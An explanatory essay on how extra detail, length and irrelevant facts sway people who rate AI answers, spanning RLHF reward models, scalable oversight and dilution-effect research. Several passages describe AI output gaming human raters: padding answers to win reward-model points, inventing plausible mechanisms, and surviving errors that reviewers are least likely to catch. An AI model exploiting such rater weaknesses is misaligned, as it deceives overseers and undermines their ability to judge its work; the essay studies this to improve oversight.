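# How the amount of supporting detail misleads people who evaluate AI output

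## How people rate AI output, and where extra detail comes in

Companies that build AI chatbots rely on people called raters to compare and score the chatbots' answers. Developers use these ratings to train a model, test it or catch its mistakes. An answer can contain any number of facts, reasoning steps and citations, and an AI can easily add more. Psychologists and AI researchers have studied whether more supporting detail makes people more confident in an answer, or more favourable to it, than its content warrants.

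Mercury is the closest planet to Earth on average over time. Venus comes nearer to Earth than any other planet does, but it also spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun. Suppose an AI is asked which planet is closest on average and gives two answers, both of them Venus. The short answer takes two sentences and gives the reason that the orbit of Venus lies nearest to Earth's. The long answer reaches the same wrong conclusion but fills a page with details, including the size of both orbits, the distance at closest approach, the surface temperature, the Soviet probe that landed there in 1970 and the fact that a day on Venus is longer than its year. It also cites ten real sources that support these details.

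A rater given three minutes for each answer would have time to look up the one claim in the two sentences, but not to check the whole page. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid raters to check single sentences from AI answers against the web. The raters checked 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. When an AI fact-checker was less sure about the sentences, they checked 14.2 an hour, taking more than four minutes each. At those speeds, a rater could check about one citation in three minutes and would need between 24 and 42 minutes to check all ten. The one check would probably find no error, since everything on the page except the conclusion is true. Some raters might then trust the page more than the two sentences. Others might wonder why an answer about distance mentions a landing in 1970, and mark it down.

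### What raters do

How raters judge the Venus page depends a good deal on their task. The most common task in training is to choose between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie. Developers usually reduce the result to a winner and a loser. They like comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the winner only has to beat the other answer, and Lambert points out that it may just be the less incorrect of the two. A rater who compares the two Venus answers on a scale without ties has to pick one of them.

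Raters can make these choices quickly. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers compared pairs of answers with citations, each answer about 250 words long. They took 25 minutes on average to judge a batch of 15 pairs, or 100 seconds to read two answers and answer seven questions about them. The questions included which answer "explains things more in detail", which one covers more aspects of the topic and which is better overall. The researchers didn't ask about factual correctness, because judging it would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources. That was sensible for a study on a budget, but it meant that workers were asked to rate detail directly, while accuracy could affect their ratings only if they happened to notice it.

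Raters also score one answer at a time, with a thumb up or down, a mark from 1 to 5, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each carry points. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers scored AI-written legal documents against rubrics that gave points for substance, structure and style and took points away for invented facts and irrelevant material. A rubric like that would take points off the Venus page for its probe, while a rater who only picks the better answer might not count the probe against it.

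In a third kind of task, the rater estimates the chance that an answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with an AI's explained answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised the estimates. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, instead had raters answer each question themselves and then report their confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". Confidence in the AI's answer and confidence in one's own verdict are easy to mix up, but they can move in opposite directions, since a rater can be completely confident that an answer is wrong.

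The narrowest task is to check a single claim, as in the study by Jain and colleagues. Their raters searched the web and marked each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or in no need of a source. The researchers used sentences instead of whole answers because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for sentences. Even so, individual raters matched the reference label only 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters matched it 80.6% of the time. Checking sentences would help little with the Venus page unless someone checked the right sentence.

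### From ratings to training

Developers use ratings to change how a model behaves, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard steps. A model that can already write produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters compare them in pairs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons by giving each answer a score. Finally, they train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Humans don't read most of the answers produced in this last step, because the reward model scores them instead.

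The link between scores and choices is a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that each will win half the time when raters choose between them. An answer with a one-point lead should win about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88%. Suppose raters shown two equally good answers pick the longer one in 73 pairs out of 100. The reward model fits those choices best if it scores the longer answer one point higher. The model being trained can then gain that point on any prompt by writing more. The score doesn't show which factors produced it, and *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists several: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste and even the interface the rater used.

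RLHF therefore depends on assumptions, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) names two of them: raters recognise good performance, and the reward model faithfully represents their preferences. Misleading detail undermines the first assumption. If people overrate padded answers, a reward model that faithfully represents their preferences will overrate them too.

Many developers now replace some human ratings with ratings from another AI, which follows written rules. People still influence these ratings, but less directly. Somebody has to write the rules, and as Jain and colleagues note, developers still use human judgments to train AI raters and to check how good they are.

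### When the work is too hard to check

Giving a rater three hours instead of three minutes would not help with some work, because the rater lacks the skill to check it at all. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI on work they cannot easily check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

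The best-known proposals all keep a person involved. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a human judge weighs the arguments without having to do the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, models help to supervise other models in a hierarchy that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "ultimately grounded in human judgement". Another approach splits a hard task into easier pieces for people to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing protocols of this sort will be enough, because somebody still has to put the pieces together, and pieces of evidence that share assumptions or methods provide less support than their number suggests.

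All of these schemes reduce the checking a person has to do, but they also add AI-written arguments, critiques and evidence for the person to read. The amount of detail can therefore mislead a debate judge much as it can mislead a rater comparing two answers. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem to grow. Training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, though it is hard to find a flaw in it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, nobody had documented a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production as of October 2026, and the evidence on how people cope with them comes from experiments.

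### Four things that "more detail" can mean

The long Venus answer differs from the short one in at least four ways, and people who complain about wordy chatbots tend not to distinguish them.

The more detailed answer has more words and makes more claims, meaning statements that somebody could check. Length and the number of claims often rise together, but not always. An AI can spend three paragraphs restating that Venus is near, or put a dozen figures in a single sentence. It could also attach ten links to the two-sentence answer and barely change its length, but a rater couldn't tell from the number of links whether the sources back the answer. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, who studied entries to a 2024 evaluation exercise for systems that answer from retrieved documents, treat this as a separate question of "support", or whether the information in the cited document supports what the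 answer states.

Finally, the page contains more irrelevant material. The surface temperature of Venus is irrelevant to which planet is closest, even though the figure is true, checkable and well sourced. An answer of any length can be mostly irrelevant or relevant throughout.

If raters prefer the page to the two sentences, an experimenter still does not know what they liked about it. To find out, the experimenter has to change one of these things while holding the others steady. This is tricky because an added claim usually brings more words and often a citation.

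### Preference, confidence and accuracy

Extra detail can also have separate effects on a rater's preference, confidence and accuracy. Preference is which answer the rater likes better. Confidence is how likely the rater thinks it is that an answer, or their own verdict, is right. Accuracy is how often the rater's verdicts are right. A rater might prefer the long Venus answer because it is more interesting, but think "Venus" is equally likely to be right in both versions. That rater has made no mistake about astronomy, but their preference will still count in the long answer's favor when it is used to train a reward model.

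*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairwise votes on AI answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. Yet models that did better in the votes tended to do worse on the criteria that matter for patient safety.

Confidence can be wrong in two ways, so it needs two measures. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, of all the answers a well-calibrated rater puts at 70%, about 70% are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration by grouping judgments with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. They measure discrimination with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen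 correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a rater sees ten answers, five of them right, and rates each one 60% likely to be right. The rater then sees the same conclusions with more supporting detail and rates each one 80%. The rater is now 20 points more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since all ten still have the same rating. Two other rating patterns help show how the measures differ (ties count as half in the AUC).

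| How the rater scores the ten answers | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60% | 60% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| All at 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| All at 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Right ones at 80%, wrong ones at 60% | 70% | 40 points | 1.0 |

The rater in the table who puts everything at 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The rater who gives 80% to the right answers and 60% to the wrong ones has the worst calibration but is the most useful, because anyone who knows the pattern can keep the answers rated 80% and discard the rest. Calibration and the ability to find errors also differ in real data, though less sharply. When Shi and colleagues statistically adjusted the confidence scores of AI models, the calibration error across their pooled data fell, but the scores did not necessarily get better at distinguishing correct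 answers from incorrect ones.

The move from 60% to 80% can still do damage. If an overseer approves every answer that scores 75% or more, the thinner versions all fail and the more detailed versions all pass, including the five that are wrong. But if eight of the ten answers had been right, the same move would have made the rater's confidence match the share of right answers exactly. Higher confidence is not a mistake in itself, so an experiment that reports only a rise in confidence doesn't show whether anyone was misled.

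### Longer answers are often better

Raters who prefer longer answers may be right, since longer answers often are better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a paper about removing reward models' bias toward longer answers, acknowledges that people usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer after RLHF training. It also climbed ten places on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models, and in Lambert's view the extra length helped the people voting. Lambert also says that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Both explanations are plausible, and vote counts alone can't distinguish between them.

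Counting how often evaluators choose the longer output can also mislead. Yang and colleagues had an AI write legal documents at three levels of quality, and when lawyers compared two of them, their choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. Suppose the better document in every pair had also been the longer one. Someone who knew only the lengths would see the lawyers choose the longer document about two-thirds of the time and might conclude that they were biased toward length, even though all of those choices would have been correct and the lawyers' only mistakes would have been choosing the shorter document.

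In *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. Researchers use "length bias" to mean only a preference for longer output beyond what its content justifies. To show that bias, they need either to know which answer is better independently of the rater's judgement or to lengthen an answer without adding anything of value. Both require some account of how much a given detail should count.

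## How much extra detail should change a judgment, and why people respond differently

The usual standard for how much a detail should count is Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief in light of evidence. What matters is how much more likely the rater would be to see the detail if the conclusion were right than if it were wrong. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, gives the rule in terms of odds:

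new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Suppose a rater thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, which means odds of 1 to 1. The rater then finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the answer is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the answer is right. Next, the rater finds five more facts, each just as likely to turn up whether the answer is right or wrong. Each of these facts multiplies the odds by 1, so the rater should stay at 80%. Psychologists call the first piece of evidence diagnostic and the five later facts nondiagnostic.

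When an answer about which planet is closest also gives the surface temperature of Venus, that detail could be evidence about the writer, even though it seems irrelevant to the question. A student who knows the temperature has probably studied the planets, and so is a bit more likely to get the distances right. This inference is weaker with an AI, which can include the temperature as easily in a wrong answer as in a right one. Giving some credit for such detail isn't necessarily irrational, but the right amount depends on how much more often it appears in correct answers than in wrong ones, which raters seldom know.

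### When small facts should add up

A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 is weak evidence, since it raises a rater's confidence from 50% to only 55%. Ten such facts multiply the odds by about 6.2, which raises it from 50% to 86%. A long answer can therefore deserve much more confidence than a short one, even if each fact in it is weak evidence.

This only works if the facts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the conclusion is right, one fact doesn't help us predict the others. If ten newspapers reprint the same agency story, the rater has one fact and should stop at 55%.

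Ten different facts from one source are also weaker evidence than ten facts from ten sources, because the one source may have selected them. Suppose a fair source reports a favourable fact 60% of the time when the conclusion is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. One source in ten is one-sided and reports only favourable facts, whether or not the conclusion is right. If ten separate sources each report one favourable fact, a rater who began 50% confident in the conclusion should become 82% confident. If one source reports all ten, the rater should become only 51% confident, because ten favourable facts in a row are much more likely to come from a one-sided source than from a fair one.

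An AI answer is closer to a single source, because one system chose everything in it, including which documents to cite. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) illustrate the problem with a wartime example in which Egypt reports shooting down ten Israeli planes and Israel reports losing two. More reports from Egypt would do little to settle how many planes were lost.

### Averaging instead of adding

People often don't combine evidence in this way. The psychologist Norman Anderson, who studied how people form impressions of one another, argued that they average the pieces of information they receive. Suppose you hear that a new colleague is honest and kind, and each trait is worth 8 on a likeability scale. Then you hear that they are tidy, which is worth 5. Adding the values would raise your impression from 16 to 21, but averaging them would lower it from 8 to 7, even though you have learned nothing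 bad.

More information can strengthen a judgment even when people average it. In the averaging models in Birnbaum (1974), the average includes an initial impression, which is what people would think if they knew nothing. If that impression is worth 5 and counts as much as each new trait, one trait worth 8 gives an average of 6.5, two give 7 and four give 7.4. More traits worth 8 would keep raising the judgment, though never past 8. Only a trait worth less than the current judgment would lower it.

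Lopes tested this by asking students to act as machinists. In one experiment, 39 students judged whether a milling machine was making 75% of its parts too large or 75% too small. They gave a rating after seeing a sample of ten parts, then revised it after seeing ten more from the same machine. Nine large parts out of ten is strong evidence that the machine is milling too large. Six out of ten is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, but by Bayes' theorem it should still multiply the odds by 9. When the weaker sample came second, students moved their ratings in the right direction only 25% of the time, compared with 92% when the stronger sample came second. In a similar experiment with 41 students, the figure for weaker second samples was between 29% and 35%, depending on how the students interpreted the samples.

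Lopes's explanation is that people compare each new item with their current judgment and move the judgment towards the item. This amounts to averaging, though nobody has to calculate an average. If so, neutral information should pull a judgment back towards the middle, and experiments on the dilution effect test this prediction.

People sometimes add information instead of averaging it. *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation* describes an experiment in which people rated economic status from sets of incomes. They gave higher ratings to sets with higher totals when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, but to sets with higher averages when the incomes belonged to separate members of a group. Perhaps people evaluating AI output likewise add up reasons that seem to build a single case and average reasons that look like a list.

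*Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) had 19 students sort blended faces into two families. Adding a weakly informative half of a face to a strongly informative half made the students less accurate, as averaging predicts. But in the same task, they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one alone, which plain averaging can't explain.

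### Details that make a good story

Some details make a conclusion more convincing because they fit it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

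Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If she has a 10% chance of being a bank teller, and 90% of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is both is 9%. Judging the combination more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When they removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone got the order right.

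Tversky and Kahneman found that 57% of people still rated a feminist bank teller as likelier when the other option was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". They tried this wording because people might have taken "bank teller" alone to mean one who isn't a feminist. On the original wording, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

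Misreading is even less likely to explain another of their experiments, because each person saw only one version of the event. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group, mostly professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14%. A second group estimated the probability that both Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, and their average was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the forecast less probable, but it also gave a reason for the break in relations, and the average estimate was more than three times as high.

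The effect depends on how the detail relates to the rest of the claim. In another of their problems, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when the man over 55 and the man who had had a heart attack were different people. By this account, the size of Venus's orbit should do more than the 1970 landing to make the long answer convincing, because the orbit seems to explain why Venus would be the closest planet.

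A supporting detail can be evidence for an answer's conclusion and may make the conclusion more probable. It can also be one more claim that has to be true for the whole answer to be true. Tversky and Kahneman describe a lawyer who fills in guesses about a suspect's motive. The guesses make the case more coherent, but "such additions can only lower probability", because the lawyer has asserted more without finding anything out. An AI that invents a plausible mechanism to support its conclusion is doing much the same thing.

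### Why would anyone mention it?

Habits of conversation may also affect how people treat irrelevant detail. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes sticking to what is relevant. Someone who asks a friend which planet is closest, and hears about the surface temperature of Venus, may assume that the temperature is relevant to the answer. This assumption is sensible with people but less safe with an AI whose training may have rewarded it for writing more.

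The same habit could also make raters more sceptical. If they expect the best evidence first and then read about a space probe, they may conclude that the AI had nothing better to offer. Researchers could test this account by telling raters that a computer added the details at random. The details should then have much less effect on raters who had assumed they were relevant, but might still affect those who average or judge by resemblance.

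### Counting reasons, and strength without weight

Raters who don't want to assess every argument can count them instead. This works reasonably well when each argument takes effort to write, but an AI can produce ten almost as easily as two. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, investigated whether people become overconfident because they focus on the reasons for their chosen answer and disregard the reasons against it. The long Venus answer would make this easier because it gives only reasons in favour.

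In a final report on a research project, also titled *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1992) proposed that confidence depends on the balance of arguments for and against a hypothesis, and that people pay too little attention to the weight of the evidence. The idea comes from work he published with Dale Griffin the same year, in which they distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how far it can be trusted). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight.

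Tversky (1990), an earlier report in *Decision Under Conflict*, includes their coin experiment. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. After five heads in five spins, their median confidence that the coin favoured heads was 92.5%. After 19 heads in 33 spins, it was 60%. The correct figure is 88% in both cases. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Both samples contain five more heads than tails, so the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. Across all the samples, the proportion of heads influenced the students nearly six times as much as the number of spins, though the two should have mattered equally.

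If raters treat reasons the way these students treated spins, they will underrate candid answers. An answer with five reasons for its conclusion and none against looks like five heads out of five, while an answer with 19 reasons for and 14 against looks close to a toss-up. Yet if all the reasons are independent and equally good, the two answers deserve the same confidence. Real reasons are not as uniform as coin spins, but the experiment gives some cause to worry that raters will give an AI lower ratings for reporting contrary evidence.

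Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue more broadly that people often know which way a piece of information should move them, but not how far. So they respond too much to weak information and too little to strong information. Augenblick and colleagues found this pattern in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. A rater who overreacts to each of twenty weak details could end up far too confident, while one who treats the whole page as a single strong piece of evidence might not be confident enough.

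Which of these happens may depend on attention. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) presents a model of limited attention that produces the same pattern when people neglect one feature that determines how strong the evidence is. If they neglect several features at once, they can overreact to strong evidence too. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex settings, and a page with forty claims and ten links is more complex than two sentences.

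### What a partial check can find

Limited attention also makes errors harder to catch in answers with more claims, even for an unbiased rater. Suppose an answer contains one false claim, and a rater has time to check four claims chosen at random. If the answer makes four claims, the rater will always find the false one. If it makes 40, the chance of finding it is 10%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the longer answer, which has one error in 40 claims rather than one in four. Suppose instead that every claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Checking four claims then has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one error, however long the answer is. But the longer answer is much more likely to contain an error somewhere.

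| | 10 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer has no errors | 60% | 13% |
| Chance that four checks find an error | 19% | 19% |
| Chance that the answer has no errors if four checks find none | 74% | 16% |
| Share of answers with errors that pass the check | 54% | 79% |

A rater who checks four claims and finds nothing wrong has had the same experience with both answers, and could easily feel equally confident about them. Yet the shorter answer is probably free of errors and the longer one probably isn't. If the rater accepts every answer that passes, the false positive rate, or the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct, rises from 54% to 79%. (Here a single false claim makes an output wrong.)

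These figures assume that every check is correct, which is generous given how often raters in the Google DeepMind study misjudged single sentences. On the other hand, errors in real answers can cluster, and raters don't have to choose claims at random. Someone who only wants to know which planet is closest can check that claim first and ignore the other 39. The arithmetic is most worrying when the result depends on many steps, as in a long proof or a large piece of software, because one wrong step can ruin it.

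### What the accounts predict

If a rater adds five weak arguments to two strong ones, averaging should weaken the judgment, while counting should strengthen it. If an experiment finds no change in average confidence, the extra arguments might have had no effect, or some raters might have averaged while others counted. Limited attention reduces discrimination, and it could do so without changing average confidence.

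| How raters respond to detail | Predicted effect of adding more | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Following Bayes' theorem | Confidence changes only as much as the new evidence warrants | Nondiagnostic details have no effect |
| Averaging | Weaker judgments when the new details are weaker than the old ones | Removing weak details makes judgments stronger |
| Judging by resemblance | Higher confidence when the details fit or explain the conclusion | Details that don't fit have little effect |
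| Assuming relevance | Higher or lower confidence, depending on why raters think the details are there | The effect shrinks when raters learn that the details are random |
| Counting arguments | Higher confidence | Weak arguments help about as much as strong ones |
| Favouring strength over weight | Lower confidence when the new details include contrary evidence, even if the overall support is unchanged | One-sided answers beat mixed answers that deserve equal confidence |
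| Limited attention | Poorer discrimination between right and wrong answers | More time to check reduces the loss |

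## Experiments on irrelevant information: the dilution effect

If people average the evidence they read, adding irrelevant facts to relevant ones should make them less sure of a conclusion. Shanteau tested this in 1975 with two boxes of beads, as Hotaling and colleagues describe. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. An experimenter drew two white beads from one of the boxes, and participants put the chance that it was the mostly white box at 69.3% on average. The experimenter then drew one white bead and one red. That pair is equally likely to come from either box, so the estimate should not have changed. It fell to 64.0%, and after another such pair it fell to 60.6%. By Bayes' theorem the answer was about 84% throughout, so participants were underconfident from the start, and the uninformative beads lowered their confidence further.

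Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) studied how irrelevant facts about a person weaken predictions about them, and called this the dilution effect. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) describes their tasks. Participants predicted how much electric shock a person would tolerate, or how many films the person had seen, knowing a category the person belonged to that seemed to predict the answer. When they also read irrelevant facts about the person, their predictions moved back towards the middle. In another task they judged how likely someone was to be a child abuser, and the more irrelevant facts they read, the more their judgments weakened.

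Other participants predicted a student's grade point average. They made strong predictions when told only that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week, but more moderate ones when they also read irrelevant details, such as how many plants the student kept.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the GPA task as part of an experiment with 160 undergraduates. The student, Robert, studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read that he was honest and cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Participants were to predict 3.0, roughly the average at Berkeley, if they felt they had no useful information. Those who knew only his study hours predicted a GPA 0.58 points away from 3.0. Those who also read the irrelevant facts predicted one only 0.32 points away, so these facts reduced the effect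 of the study hours by nearly half.

Tetlock and Boettger used only facts that at least 80% of a separate group of students considered worthless for predicting GPA. They also checked that details such as being cheerful and playing some tennis didn't make someone sound like an average student, since that would have made an average prediction reasonable. Most of another 40 students agreed that the facts weren't signs of an average GPA.

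### Expecting to explain the judgment

Half of Tetlock and Boettger's participants expected a taped interview afterwards about how they had used the information, while the other half believed that nobody could trace their answers. Earlier studies had found that this kind of accountability reduced several other biases, but here it increased dilution. The table shows how far predictions were from the midpoint for Robert's GPA and for a second task, in which participants judged on an 11-point scale whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser.

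| What participants read | GPA, no interview | GPA, interview expected | Abuse, no interview | Abuse, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Plus facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When the extra facts supported the original ones, participants who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than anyone else, so they weren't only being cautious. They seem to have worked harder on all the material, useful or not. In their written notes, they tried to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his marks. Another decided that his cheerfulness made him superficial, and a third thought his tennis showed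 a high energy level.

Participants who read irrelevant or contradictory facts were also less confident in their predictions than other participants. However, in *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, a review of hiring research, Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020) warn that irrelevant information makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Both could be true, since a recruiter can give a candidate a middling score and still be very sure of it.

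The experiment shows that people changed their predictions for reasons they would probably reject if someone pointed them out. It can't show that the diluted predictions were less accurate, because Robert is invented and has no true GPA to compare them with.

### Resemblance or conversation?

Nisbett and colleagues explained dilution by people's habit of judging by resemblance, which Tversky and Kahneman also used to explain the Linda problem. A student who studies three hours a week closely resembles people's idea of a failing student. If the student also keeps plants and plays tennis, the resemblance is weaker, so people predict failure less strongly.

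If this is right, irrelevant facts shouldn't always dilute. *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* (Peters and Rothbart, 2000) reports two experiments in which the effect depended on how typical of a group the added facts made the person seem. For example, someone predicting how well an engineering student can repair a bicycle might raise their estimate after learning that she collects old calculators. That fact is little evidence of her skill with bicycles, but it makes her seem more like an engineer. Learning that she writes poetry might lower the estimate. On this account, Nisbett and colleagues found dilution because the facts they chose made people seem less typical.

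The rival, conversational explanation is that people assume an experimenter who mentions Robert's tennis must have a reason, so they try to use the information. Tetlock and Boettger raised this possibility themselves and suggested that dilution should disappear if the added facts were too irrelevant for anyone to connect to the question, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested the idea by having participants judge a product. Irrelevant information diluted the effect of both good and bad facts about the product, but the dilution disappeared when the researchers warned participants that some of the information might not be relevant. This is good evidence that conversational habits contribute to the effect, though a warning could also make people read more critically.

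Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to present the facts as coming from someone other than the experimenter. They gave 200 people online a summary of a real assault case in Paris, with the names changed, and asked how likely it was that the defendant had attacked the victim. Some then read that he had threatened the victim several times. Others read about the threats and also that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. When witnesses supplied these facts, the average estimate rose from 59% to 66% among people who read only about the threats, but fell from 63% to 61% among those who also read about the strides and clothes. Dilution therefore still occurred, but participants might reasonably have assumed that someone had included the witnesses' remarks in the court summary because they mattered.

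In that version, a reliable witness described the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes. In a second study, Madsen and colleagues swapped the witnesses for some participants and asked everyone to estimate how a jury would react. They found dilution only when the unreliable witness gave the irrelevant testimony. They suggest that the reliability of the witness giving the irrelevant testimony matters, but the swap also made the testimony about the threats unreliable. That testimony no longer raised estimates of guilt, so there was little effect for the irrelevant testimony to dilute.

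### Attempts to remove it

In three experiments with 259 participants, reported in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) found that explicitly telling people to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones did not reduce dilution. It disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant facts before making their judgment. Kemmelmeier takes this as support for the resemblance explanation over the conversational one, because someone who knows that a fact is irrelevant no longer has a conversational reason to use it, but the fact can still affect their picture of the person.

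Researchers in Taiwan compared five thinking goals with having no particular goal. The five goals were to be unbiased, to prepare to explain the judgment to others, to consider the opposite conclusion, and to think about the task in one of two ways that made it more personally important. Only considering the opposite eliminated dilution. The researchers suggest that an opposite conclusion gives people a second reference point for correcting their first judgment. Because trying to be unbiased didn't work, adding a line to the rating instructions that asks for it may not fix the problem.

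### Auditors

Auditors are a better comparison than undergraduates for people overseeing AI, because auditors evaluate evidence for a living and some of it comes from clients with an interest in misleading them.

Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, asked auditors how much a company's risk of fraud had changed. They reported smaller changes when the file mixed relevant and irrelevant evidence. Where the relevant evidence pointed to a higher risk, irrelevant facts that were favorable or unfavorable to the company diluted judgments more than neutral ones did. Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the Dilution Effect, and Conservatism in Auditors' Fraud Judgments*, also found that irrelevant facts lowered estimates of fraud risk. They told some auditors that they might have to defend their answers before a panel of experienced colleagues.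 Those auditors gave higher fraud estimates overall but did not dilute more than the others. They may have been worried about missing a fraud, whereas the students in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment may have been trying not to overlook any facts.

Later results on accountability are mixed. Glover (1997) found that it had no significant effect on dilution among auditors, but Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that it affected how often and how strongly internal auditors showed the dilution effect.

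Glover also put some auditors under time pressure, and irrelevant facts influenced them less, apparently because they went straight to the important facts. Experience may help too. In *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence* (Shelton, 1999), irrelevant facts changed audit seniors' judgments about whether a company could stay in business, but did not significantly change those of the more experienced managers and partners. But Perry reports that irrelevant facts influenced auditors more when Wood (2012) had them fill in a list of fraud risk factors before estimating the risk.

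Perry's own study found dilution in both directions among 149 auditors and other accounting professionals. After reading irrelevant information about a client, they lowered risk assessments that had been high and raised those that had been low.

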